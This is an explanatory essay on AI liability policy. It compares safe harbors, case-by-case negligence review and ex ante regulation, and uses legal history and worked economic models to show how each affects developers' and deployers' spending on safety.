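# Safe harbors and case-by-case review in AI regulation: how each affects the effort put into safety

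## What is a safe harbor, and how does it differ from case-by-case review?

A safe harbor is a legal provision that protects a firm from liability or penalty once it has taken specified steps, even if a full review of the facts would have found it at fault. The usual alternative is case-by-case review, in which a court or agency examines all the facts of a case, normally after something has gone wrong, and decides whether the conduct was reasonable. Legislators writing AI laws must choose between these approaches or combine them. The firms affected are developers, which build or train an AI model or system, and deployers, which use one with customers, patients, workers or the public. Many proposals also involve a certifier, an outside body whose approval or audit shows that a firm has met a rule's conditions.

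### A rule inside a standard

Suppose a city bans vehicles from its parks "unless reasonably required by the circumstances". A gardener with a pickup truck and a film crew with a van can each argue for being let in, and somebody has to weigh each argument on its facts. If the city then adds a clause saying that emergency vehicles on official business may always enter, an ambulance driver responding to a call no longer has to argue for entry. Lawyers have discussed versions of this example since 1958. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts how the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart posed the original puzzle that year and Lon Fuller replied by asking about a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial.

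The city's ban is what lawyers call a standard, a test in general terms such as "reasonable" that a decision-maker applies to each case. The clause about emergency vehicles is a rule, because it specifies in advance which facts decide the case. A safe harbor is a rule within a standard, and meeting it is enough to comply but not required. The ambulance is allowed in under the rule, while the gardener's truck is still judged under the general standard and may be allowed in too.

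Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, describes safe harbors as rules under which particular facts comply with the law, without settling whether other facts comply. One of her examples is E-Verify, a federal database that more than a million US employers use each year to check whether a new employee may legally work. An employer that ran the check faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. Skipping the check is not itself illegal, and an employer can rely on other proof instead, such as a green card.

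*Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), a University of Texas School of Law profile of Morse's research, describes a safe harbor that had a worse result. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if they placed no more than 8.5 percent of students in special education. A higher share remained lawful, but administrators treated 8.5 percent as the legal limit. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

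### How a court judges carelessness

Where no safe harbor applies, most lawsuits over accidents depend on whether the defendant was negligent, meaning that they failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The best-known account of this standard is Judge Learned Hand's, in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

In January 1944, two men working from a tug in New York Harbor badly adjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a pier, and the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose. A court had to decide whether his absence counted as carelessness by the barge's owner.

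Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule. His own court had found fault when a barge's attendant went ashore for breakfast, but not when another's left from nine in the morning until half past one on his own business. Hand explained that the results varied because the owner's duty depends on the probability that the vessel breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand concluded that, in a crowded wartime harbor, the company should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking itself.

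Lawyers call this the Hand formula. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) applies a version of it to product design, in which P × L is the expected harm that the precaution would eliminate. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 on testing that would cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. The testing would prevent $500,000 in expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If the testing cost $800,000, skipping it would be reasonable. In real disputes the figures are seldom this clear, and a judge or jury has to estimate them after the harm has occurred. Under a safe harbor, whoever chooses the required steps makes the estimate beforehand, at least implicitly.

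A firm cannot avoid the comparison by showing that it did what everyone else did. Hand had rejected that argument fifteen years earlier, in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The trial judge found that the tugs would have heard weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater if they had carried working radio receivers. According to the passage that Whitney reproduces in *Economics 319*, only one line of coastal carriers equipped its tugs with radios, although a reliable set cost little.

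Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he wrote that a whole trade may lag behind and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows that later courts have kept quoting that line. An AI developer that left out a cheap and effective test therefore could not end a negligence case by proving that its competitors left it out too.

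### What following a process can do for a firm

The phrase "safe harbor" is a poor guide to how much protection a law gives. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, notes that Congress almost never uses it as a label. Only a handful of section titles in the US Code contain the term, while it appears in the notes on court decisions under hundreds of sections. Judges and officials mostly supply the name. In AI policy, the term also describes legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems. That is a separate question, but *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, covers both.

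It is safer to look at the legal effect. A law can attach any of six effects to the fact that a firm followed a prescribed process, and these effects can be roughly ranked.

| Effect of following the process | Who must prove what | Can a careless firm still lose? |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The injured person proves the claim as usual, and the jury never hears that the firm complied | Yes |
| Evidence of care | The injured person proves carelessness; the firm may show compliance, and the jury decides how much it counts | Yes |
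| Reduced penalty | The injured person or an agency proves the violation; the firm then proves compliance to lower the sum | Yes, but it pays less |
| Rebuttable presumption | The firm proves compliance; the other side must then bring evidence that the firm was careless | Yes, if the other side has the evidence |
| Affirmative defense | The firm raises the defense and proves every element of it | Yes, if it cannot prove an element |
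| Full immunity | The firm proves that it met the conditions, and evidence of carelessness no longer matters | No |

Courts rarely exclude evidence of compliance altogether, and they do so mainly in strict liability cases, where a defendant can be liable for harm even if it was not careless. Michael Sullivan was seriously injured when the platform of a mobile scaffold gave way under him, and he sued the maker and the retailer in Pennsylvania under strict liability. The trial judge barred all evidence that the scaffold met federal workplace-safety rules and industry standards. The lawyers covered the certification stickers on a sample scaffold before jurors examined it, and the jury awarded $2.5 million.

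In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of compliance evidence, on the ground that the case concerned the product's condition and the evidence would draw the jury toward the maker's conduct. By the defendants' count, at least 45 states would have let the jury hear it.

A reduced penalty is simpler. The firm is still held liable, and its compliance only lowers the amount it pays. For example, an agency might halve the fine of a deployer that had carried out the required risk assessment before its system caused harm.

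Rebuttable presumptions vary in strength. In an ordinary negligence suit, the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that the firm took due care changes the result mainly where the law demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it. Ausness (1996), in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, discusses such a proposal for manufacturers. A product that met federal regulations would count as safe unless the injured person produced "clear and convincing" evidence that the regulation was inadequate, a heavier burden than the usual civil test of more likely than not.

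How much protection an affirmative defense gives depends on its elements, which are the facts the defendant must prove. A statute might, for example, protect a deployer that followed a named risk-management framework and corrected the faults it discovered. The deployer would have to prove both, and it might well fail on the second if reports of the fault had sat unread in its inbox for a month. Drafters can bring such a defense close to full immunity by making a certificate the only element, or move it back toward ordinary negligence by adding "and took reasonable care". Several recent AI laws use defenses that fall between these two extremes.

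E-Verify and the federal vaccine statute offer the strongest protection. As Geistfeld notes, the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that the vaccine statute displaces every state-law claim that a vaccine is defectively designed, so a jury never considers whether a different design would have been safer. The holding did not extend to other kinds of claims, such as one about a contaminated batch.

### Where US law starts

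Unless a legislature has provided otherwise, a US firm's compliance with a safety regulation is generally evidence of care, but a jury may still find the firm negligent. The standard statement of this rule is in the Restatements, which are summaries of case law that many courts adopt. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes them. Under section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a firm that complies with a statute or regulation can still be found negligent if a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions. Section 4(b) of the Restatement (Third) on products liability (1998) applies the same idea to defective products. A court properly considers compliance when deciding whether a design or warning was defective, but it can still find a defect.

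Breaking a regulation can settle the question of whether a firm was careless, which compliance rarely does. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), anyone who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect the class of people the victim belongs to.

Geistfeld traces the compliance half of this to an 1892 railroad case, *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*. The railroad had taken the precautions a statute required at a crossing, but the Supreme Court held that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what ordinary care would require at every crossing, and that "each case must stand upon its own merits".

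Critics have long objected that finding a compliant firm negligent shows too little respect for expert regulators. Geistfeld answers that a court can defer fully to a regulator and still find negligence, because the regulator may have considered only some of the risks. Suppose a precaution costs $300,000 and would prevent $200,000 of expected harm of one type and $250,000 of another. A regulator concerned only with the first type would not require it, but a court that has to count both would, because together they come to $450,000. The court can accept that the regulation was sound for its own purpose and treat it as a minimum.

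Geistfeld argues that, by the same logic, compliance is a complete defense when an agency has weighed the full range of risks and precautions and chosen the level of safety it thinks best. Courts have occasionally accepted this defense, for example in cases about railroad crossings with no unusual hazard.

Ausness sees less deference in practice. He found that very few jurisdictions treated compliance as a complete defense and that the ordinary compliance defense gave manufacturers "virtually no protection". He wanted a stronger defense that would protect makers of compliant products unless the injured person showed that the federal standard was obsolete or inadequate. That exception brings him closer to Geistfeld than the title of his article suggests, because both make protection depend on the quality of the standard. This condition is demanding for AI, because on Geistfeld's reasoning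 a court should treat compliance with an AI safety standard as conclusive only if the people who wrote it had considered the kind of harm that later occurred.

The burden of proof may matter more with AI than it did with barges. NTIA reported that people harmed by AI systems can have trouble proving, or even recognizing, that a system caused the harm. If the relevant test records are missing or out of reach, a presumption of due care defeats the injured person's claim, because that person cannot rebut it. Under an affirmative defense, the firm loses its protection instead, because it has to prove the defense and cannot.

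The firm in court may also not be the one that holds the records. A deployer, such as a hospital that licenses a diagnostic model, may know little more than its patients about how the developer tested the model. Developers say they lack information too. Salesforce told NTIA that customers choose how to use its general tools, and that only the customer knows what the affected person has been told. A safe harbor for AI therefore has to specify whose conduct it covers, and a certificate that protects the developer need not protect the hospital. NTIA left open whether the auditor should be liable for a faulty audit.

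## How does each rule change what a firm spends on safety?

Learned Hand compared the cost of one precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Economists make the same comparison for every amount a firm might spend. If a firm spends x on care, an accident causing harm H occurs with probability p(x). The firm and its victims together bear an expected cost of x + p(x)H, and the best level of spending minimizes this sum. Shavell (1986) used this sum to analyze liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, assuming that each extra unit of care reduces the risk by less than the one before.

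Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause one accident, which would do $100 million in harm. The developer can spend up to $4 million on safety, in steps of $1 million. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on care (x) | Chance of an accident (p) | Expected harm (pH) | Total cost (x + pH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6% | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 6 |
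| 3 | 3.5% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 7.2 |

The first $1 million spent on safety prevents $4 million of expected harm, and the second prevents $2 million. The third would prevent only $500,000, which is less than it costs. On these figures, the best amount to spend is therefore $2 million, even though a 4 percent chance of an accident remains.

A developer that cares only about profit considers only its own costs, and the legal rule determines how much of the harm those costs include.

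### When the standard is clear

Suppose courts hold the developer negligent if it spent less than $2 million on safety, and everyone knows this. If it spends nothing, it expects to pay $10 million in damages. If it spends $1 million, it expects to pay $6 million in damages, for a total of $7 million. If it spends $2 million, it owes no damages even if an accident happens, because it took due care. Its total cost is lowest at $2 million, so it spends that much.

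That fall is large enough that the developer would also obey a mistaken standard. If courts wrongly required $4 million in safety spending, a developer that spent $2 million would expect to pay $6 million in all, so it would spend the $4 million instead. A clear standard therefore gives good results only if the courts set it at a good figure.

Strict liability also leads a developer with ample assets to spend $2 million, because it pays for all the harm it causes and so its own cost is the total cost in the table. But it now expects to pay $6 million for safety and harm combined, which affects whether it releases the model. Suppose the model is worth $5 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Releasing it would do more harm than good, and a strictly liable developer would hold it back. Under the negligence standard, the developer would release it and come out $3 million ahead,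 because the victims would bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm. Shavell points out this weakness of negligence. Full immunity has the same weakness, since an immune developer does not pay for the remaining harm either.

### When nobody can predict the courts

Standards of care are rarely this clear in advance, as Hand's barge cases showed. The next table shows how the developer would fare before two imaginary sets of courts. The demanding courts nearly always hold a developer liable if it did little, and seldom do if it did a lot. The lax courts find liability less often and give less weight to what the developer spent. Each cost is the developer's spending plus the damages it expects to pay, in millions of dollars.

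| Spending | Chance of liability after an accident, demanding courts | Developer's cost | Chance of liability after an accident, lax courts | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 6.4 | 35% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 20% | 3.7 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.3 | 20% | 4.6 |

The developer spends $3 million when it faces the demanding courts, which is too much. The third million cuts its expected damages from $2 million to $0.7 million, but only $0.25 million of this saving comes from fewer accidents. The other $1.05 million comes from a better chance of escaping blame for the accidents that still happen. The developer spends too little under the lax courts, only $1 million, because a second million would prevent $2 million of harm but save the developer just $0.9 million in damages.

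Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, worked out when each mistake occurs. Later writers usually cite the journal article of the following year, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Write q(x) for the chance that a court finds the developer liable after an accident, so that the developer's cost is x + q(x)p(x)H. Starting from the best level of spending, one more dollar of care changes this cost by

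(1 − q) × |p′| × H − |q′| × p × H

where |p′| and |q′| are the amounts by which the extra dollar lowers the chance of an accident and the chance of liability. The first term is the part of the dollar's benefit that the developer does not receive, because it might have escaped liability anyway. The second term is its gain from being less likely to pay for the accidents that remain. If the first term is larger, the developer spends too little. If the second is larger, it spends too much.

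Calfee and Craswell found that firms may well take too much care even when courts' errors average out, with the possible standards lying evenly on both sides of the right one.

The effect of uncertainty depends on how courts calculate damages. In the example, a negligent developer pays for the whole accident, but a court could instead charge it only for the risk it added. A developer that spent $1 million when it should have spent $2 million created a 6 percent risk instead of a 4 percent one, so it would pay only for the extra two percentage points. Under this rule, uncertainty can lead to too little care but not too much, because a firm that narrowly misses the standard owes almost nothing. The developer facing the demanding courts would go back to spending $2 million. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on legal error divides the theory into two branches according to how courts calculate damages.

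Calfee and Craswell also corrected the common advice to multiply damages by one over the chance of being caught. The lax courts find a developer that spent $2 million liable 30 percent of the time, so following the advice would multiply damages by about 3.3 and lead the developer to spend $3 million, which is too much. Raising damages by a fifth would be enough to bring spending to $2 million. With the demanding courts, damages would have to fall by about a quarter. These adjustments require knowing how courts respond to different levels of care, and Calfee and Craswell concede that very little is known about that.

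Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favorable rules if they are clear. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article on uncertain standards, firms tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower. If that is right, vague standards produce too little care more often than too much, and the lax courts are the better guide to practice.

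### What immunity is worth to a developer

Full immunity gives a developer a fixed cost in place of uncertain liability. The developer will pay that cost if it is lower than what it expects to pay without immunity, which is $3.7 million before the demanding courts and $3.1 million before the lax ones. These amounts limit what a safe harbor can require, because developers will decline one that costs them more.

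Suppose a statute grants immunity to any developer that spends at least $1 million on effective care. The developer spends exactly that, because spending more would not reduce its liability any further. If it previously faced the demanding courts, its spending drops from $3 million to $1 million and the chance of an accident rises from 3.5 to 6 percent. If it faced the lax courts, it was already spending $1 million, so the safe harbor leaves the risk unchanged and only saves the developer $2.1 million in expected damages that would have gone to victims.

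Now suppose immunity costs $4 million. Under the demanding courts, the developer's total cost without immunity is only $3.7 million, so it declines the offer and keeps spending $3 million on safety. Under the lax courts, it has even less reason to accept. The offer therefore has no effect on safety spending, though its drafters may believe they have set a high standard.

A safe harbor at $2 million does better than either. A developer facing the demanding courts cuts its spending from $3 million to $2 million, one facing the lax courts raises its spending from $1 million to $2 million, and both save money overall. If the harbor requires $3 million, both still accept it, but the developer facing the lax courts goes from too little care to too much. A harbor can therefore correct both the overspending and the underspending that unpredictable courts cause, if it is set near the right level and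 low enough that firms still accept it. A weaker protection, such as a presumption of due care, would be worth less to the developer because it would lower the chance of liability without removing it.

The walk-away price matters most when participation is voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme and describes a full safe harbor from lawsuits over users' misuse of a model as the ideal incentive for firms to join. On the figures above, developers facing lax courts would join only if membership cost them less than $3.1 million. The fewer lawsuits developers expect to lose, the less a certifier can require of them in return for immunity.

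### Why firms gather at the edge of a harbor

In the example, every developer that accepts immunity spends exactly the required amount. Susan Morse noticed the same behavior during eight years as a tax lawyer. A University of Texas School of Law profile of her describes clients who tailored the terms of a merger to be certain of favorable tax treatment. In her simplest illustration, if the government tells lobbyists that it will not question up to $10 of food and drink for a public official, they tend to spend exactly $10.

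Two kinds of firm end up at the level of effort the harbor requires. Those that would have done less do a little more to gain its protection, while those that would have done more stop there because extra effort no longer protects them from anything. Risk aversion strengthens this effect. The developer in the example cares only about average costs, but Morse lists aversion to risk and uncertainty among the reasons intermediaries treat the edge of a harbor as the limit of the law. A risk-averse developer would pay somewhat more than $3.7 million to avoid the demanding courts.

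*Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse, 2016) compares safe harbors with their opposite, sure shipwrecks. A sure shipwreck is a rule that certain conduct always breaks the law, and it leaves all other conduct to the general standard. According to *convergence versus bunching* (2015), a blog notice of the article, Morse's central claim is that the two kinds of rule create different incentives.

Suppose the law creates a sure shipwreck by declaring that spending less than $2 million is always negligent, and leaves higher spending to the courts. Under lax courts, spending $1 million would then cost the developer $7 million in total, so it raises its spending to $2 million. Under demanding courts, the developer still spends $3 million, because spending $2 million would leave it with a 50 percent chance of liability after an accident. A sure shipwreck therefore raises the spending of careless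 firms without giving careful ones a reason to cut back. A legislature more worried about too little care than too much has some reason to prefer it to a safe harbor.

### When the harbor rewards the wrong work

The harbor described so far requires spending that reduces risk, but a certifier often cannot tell whether the required spending does so. Suppose a developer gets immunity by preparing documents that cost $1 million and leave the chance of an accident at 10 percent. The developer prepares the documents and does nothing else, because any real precaution would only add to its costs. Expected harm is $10 million, so society bears $11 million in all, $1 million more than if the developer had taken no care and prepared no documents.

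*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this happens even when everyone means well. In its model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, choosing efforts t at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only imperfect signals of those efforts, μ(t) plus random error. If pay rises with the signals at rates α, the employee picks the efforts that maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t), and earns nothing for a task that leaves no signal. If the employee's cost depends only on total effort, an hour on an unmeasured task means giving up a paid hour on a measured one, so raising the pay for measured work reduces effort on unmeasured work.

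Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who passed pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They showed that the critics could be right to want a flat wage, even where good measures exist and teachers respond strongly to pay. In general, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for the same person's time.

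Safety work at an AI company also includes both tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check. A certifier can easily check whether a developer ran a list of tests and filed the results, but would find it much harder to check how long engineers spent investigating a strange result that no test was designed to find. If immunity depends on the list, a developer with a fixed number of safety staff has a reason to move them to the listed tests.

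One of Morse's cases shows how people meet a measured target in the easiest way. In the 1990s the US Department of Education treated a college's sports program as nondiscriminatory if its ratio of female to male athletes was close to that of the student body. According to the law school's profile, the rule encouraged colleges to expand women's sports, but some also improved the ratio by cutting men's teams. They never cut football, but they did cut wrestling and gymnastics, which had fewer powerful supporters.

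The flat wage has no good counterpart in liability law, because a firm that pays the same whatever it does has no legal reason to take care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, which has a closer counterpart, is for employers to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks in another. A legislature could similarly grant immunity only for the kinds of harm that the required tests measure well, and leave all other harms to case-by-case review.

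### Firms that cannot pay

Liability affects a firm only up to the value of what it can lose. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the harm as if it were $30,000. A person or company in this position is called judgment-proof.

If a strictly liable developer has $30 million in assets, a 10 percent chance of an accident has an expected cost to it of $3 million rather than $10 million. Its total expected cost is $3 million if it spends nothing on care, $2.8 million if it spends $1 million and $3.2 million if it spends $2 million, so it spends $1 million. Like Shavell's model, this ignores the fact that spending on care also uses up assets. The developer would spend nothing on care if it had less than $25 million in assets, and it would spend the right amount only if it had more than $50 million.

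If the standard is clear, negligence gives firms with limited assets more reason to take care than strict liability does. A developer with $30 million that meets a $2 million standard pays $2 million and owes nothing, whereas its best option below the standard would cost it $2.8 million. It would take no care only if its assets fell below $20 million. Shavell proved that this advantage is general, because care lets a firm escape liability entirely under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability. A safe harbor that requires $2 million of spending has the same advantage. A strictly liable developer with $30 million would accept it and spend more on safety, but one with $15 million would decline it and take no care. Immunity is worth least to the firms with the fewest assets, whose incentives most need strengthening.

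Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance. If the developer with $30 million insured itself for the full $100 million, seven-tenths of its premium would cover losses it would never otherwise have paid. A legislature could make insurance compulsory. If insurers can observe the developer's precautions and price them, the premium follows the expected harm and the developer spends $2 million. If they cannot, the premium is the same whatever the developer does, so it spends nothing, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with its own $30 million at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this reasoning to the most advanced AI, argues that no-fault liability generally works well alongside insurers' oversight.

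Shavell found drawbacks in most of the other remedies he considered. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that could have paid for the harm they would cause on average. Extending liability to a parent company or another party with money helps only if that party can control the firm's conduct. Direct safety regulation works regardless of a firm's assets, but only as well as the regulator can design it, and it doesn't stop firms from doing risky activities too often.

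### Where the model fits AI poorly

Nobody has a table like the developer's for a real AI system. The model assumes that the firm knows how much each million of safety spending reduces the risk. Whoever sets a safe harbor needs to know this too, and must also guess how courts would decide cases without one, in addition to bearing the cost of writing the rule. The model also assumes that the same table applies to every developer. A developer whose system could do $300 million of harm with the same accident probabilities ought to spend $3 million, but a harbor at $2 million would lead it to spend only $2 million. When the possible harm is larger than any company could pay for, the judgment-proof problem applies to every developer.

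The model also assumes that victims can identify the firm that harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. If victims could trace only one accident in three, even a strictly liable developer with unlimited assets would spend $1 million on safety instead of $2 million. Hard-to-trace harms therefore move safety spending toward the level expected under lax courts, however strict the courts are.

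Even a victim who finds the right firm may not recover the whole loss. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They were then told that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. In the first round, 36 percent put some blame on the AI. Depending on how one counts, part of that blame shifted to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of those cases.

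Most deployers would prefer jurors who shift blame to the victim. Where the law subtracts the victim's share of fault from the award, each point of blame that moves to the victim lowers what the deployer pays and weakens its reason to take care. Calfee and Craswell noted that their equations cover this case if the firm's share of the fault replaces its chance of liability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception that would let victims collect their full award from any party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. Deployers would then no longer gain when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but the victim's own share of fault would still reduce the award. The jurors in the Nguyen study read short written scenarios, without lawyers or deliberation, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain.

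Firms have reasons besides liability to avoid accidents, such as the risk of losing customers. Of the factors the model omits, this one most helps the case for safe harbors. Suppose the developer has full immunity for spending $1 million, but each accident costs it some amount in lost business. It will spend a second million only if that amount exceeds $50 million, half the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) combines all such pressures, including insurance requirements, legal enforcement and reputation, into a single measure of how much unverified risk costs the firm that deploys it. As that measure approaches zero, spending on verification falls to the lowest feasible level. Immunity removes only the legal pressure, so its effect on safety spending depends on how strong the other pressures are.

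*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how strongly incentives other than liability encourage safety. In its economic model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. The provider is not liable and loses no reputation, but it still invests in safety because the businesses pay higher fees for a safer model. It may invest too little, however, because the fees give it only part of the benefit. The results are similar when the provider is liable. Tsoy's cost function, which follows research on how AI models improve with more training data, also has the diminishing returns that Shavell assumed. But the analysis covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it does not show that the market would restrain a developer immune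 from liability where the stakes are highest.

Competition can instead discourage spending on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to less cautious rivals. Because of those lost customers, the second $1 million that developer spends on safety costs it more than $1 million, so a safe harbor that requires $2 million in safety spending would have to offer more to be worth taking.

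A model with a single firm also cannot show how a rule for one company changes the behavior of another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the businesses that adapt a general AI model, while stronger rules that also cover its provider can improve both safety and performance. Tsoy did not find this effect and attributes it to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's simplified cost function and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. In his model, minimum safety levels raised investment whether they applied to the provider or to the businesses, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

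## When is it better to fix the test in advance than to judge afterwards?

A safe harbor at $2 million worked best in the developer's example, but whoever set it had to know before any accident that $2 million was the right figure. A court decides this after an accident has shown at least one way the system can fail. However, the developer has to choose its precautions before then, by guessing what the court will want.

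### The cost of writing a rule

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires in advance, while a court decides what a standard requires after the event, so anyone who wants to comply with a standard must predict the court's decision. Rules therefore usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. The legislature pays to write a law once, but the costs of interpreting and applying it recur with every decision and lawsuit, so a rule is the better choice when similar cases come up often.

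Suppose a rule specifying safety tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, costs $6 million more to enact than a general duty of reasonable care. Developers release ten such models a year, and the rule saves $100,000 in legal advice on each. There is a lawsuit every two years, and the rule makes it $1 million cheaper to decide. The total saving averages $1.5 million a year, so the rule pays for itself after four years.

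Suppose a rule for hospitals that adopt diagnostic software costs the same $6 million. If 500 hospitals a year each save $20,000 on advice, and two lawsuits a year each cost $1 million less, the rule saves $12 million a year and pays for itself in six months. On cost alone, fixed tests suit common uses of AI better than frontier development.

A safe harbor takes longer to pay off than a mandatory rule, because firms outside it still need advice about the general standard. If only a third of the frontier developers used the harbor, and the savings shrank in proportion, it would take twelve years to pay off instead of four.

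Kaplow's other main point is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small clinic that cannot afford a legal opinion on "reasonable care" may guess, but it can read a checklist. Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule with different tests for different systems, and a court can apply a standard crudely, though critics often call rules crude.

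### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares controlling a risk through lawsuits with controlling it through safety rules that an authority imposes on everyone. Which is better depends on whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

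Frontier developers know more than regulators about their own models, including the training data, the internal test results and the price of another month of testing. But some relevant facts lie outside any one company. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), splits the possible harm into a part that only the firm knows and a part that only the regulator knows. With AI, the regulator's part might include intelligence about groups trying to misuse models, or a pattern in incident reports from several companies. Developers that underestimate this part will take too little care even if they expect to pay for all the harm they cause, and a required precaution can correct the mistake.

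For frontier AI, two risks favor setting rules in advance. The harm may exceed what the developer can pay, and the developer may escape suit because the harm is hard to trace to it.

Running costs favor different approaches for different firms. Lawsuits cost little unless somebody suffers harm, whereas inspectors also have to visit firms that would never have caused any. An agency could afford to examine every company that builds frontier models, because there are few of them, but it could not examine every shop with a chatbot.

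Shavell concluded that the law broadly follows these considerations, using liability for most ordinary accidents and direct regulation for major hazards to health and the environment. By the same reasoning, liability is the right tool for a shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen needs rules in advance.

Those rules would have to be mandatory, though, and a safe harbor is optional. As the earlier example showed, immunity does little for a developer that expects no lawsuits or could not pay if it lost one. The two strongest reasons for fixing the test in advance are therefore also reasons to doubt that a safe harbor will lead developers to meet that test.

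### Combining a minimum with liability

Legislatures can also combine the two methods, and Shavell's companion model shows why this often works better than either alone. Suppose three developers face the accident probabilities from the earlier example but could cause harm of $30 million, $100 million and $300 million respectively. They ought to spend $1 million, $2 million and $3 million on safety. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it has to require the same safety spending from all three. The developers are strictly liable, but victims manage to sue in only seven out of ten accidents.

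| Arrangement | Spending by the three developers | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0, 2, 3 | 22.5 |
| Required minimum of 2, no liability | 2, 2, 2 | 23.2 |
| Required minimum of 1, plus liability | 1, 2, 3 | 22.3 |
| Safe harbor: immunity for spending 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 28.8 |

Liability alone fails for the developer that poses the smallest risk, because it expects to pay too little in damages to take care. A uniform requirement alone makes that developer spend too much on safety and lets the most dangerous one spend too little. When the regulator combines the two, the requirement can be lower than it would be without liability, because it only has to address the developer that liability doesn't motivate. Shavell proved that this holds generally, unless liability is so weak that no firm does more than the required minimum, in which case adding liability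 to regulation has no benefit.

The rules in the last two rows both require $1 million and differ only in that compliance with the last one ends the victim's claim. Under that rule, the two more dangerous developers spend less on safety.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favor combining the two, but their reason is that firms do not know how much care a court will demand. Their model assumes that every victim sues and every firm can pay. They prove in the working-paper version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen 1987) that, under a negligence rule, this uncertainty leads firms to take too little care if it is large enough and too much if it is small enough. Their example of large uncertainty is genetic engineering, then a new technology with few precedents, and frontier AI is in a similar position today.

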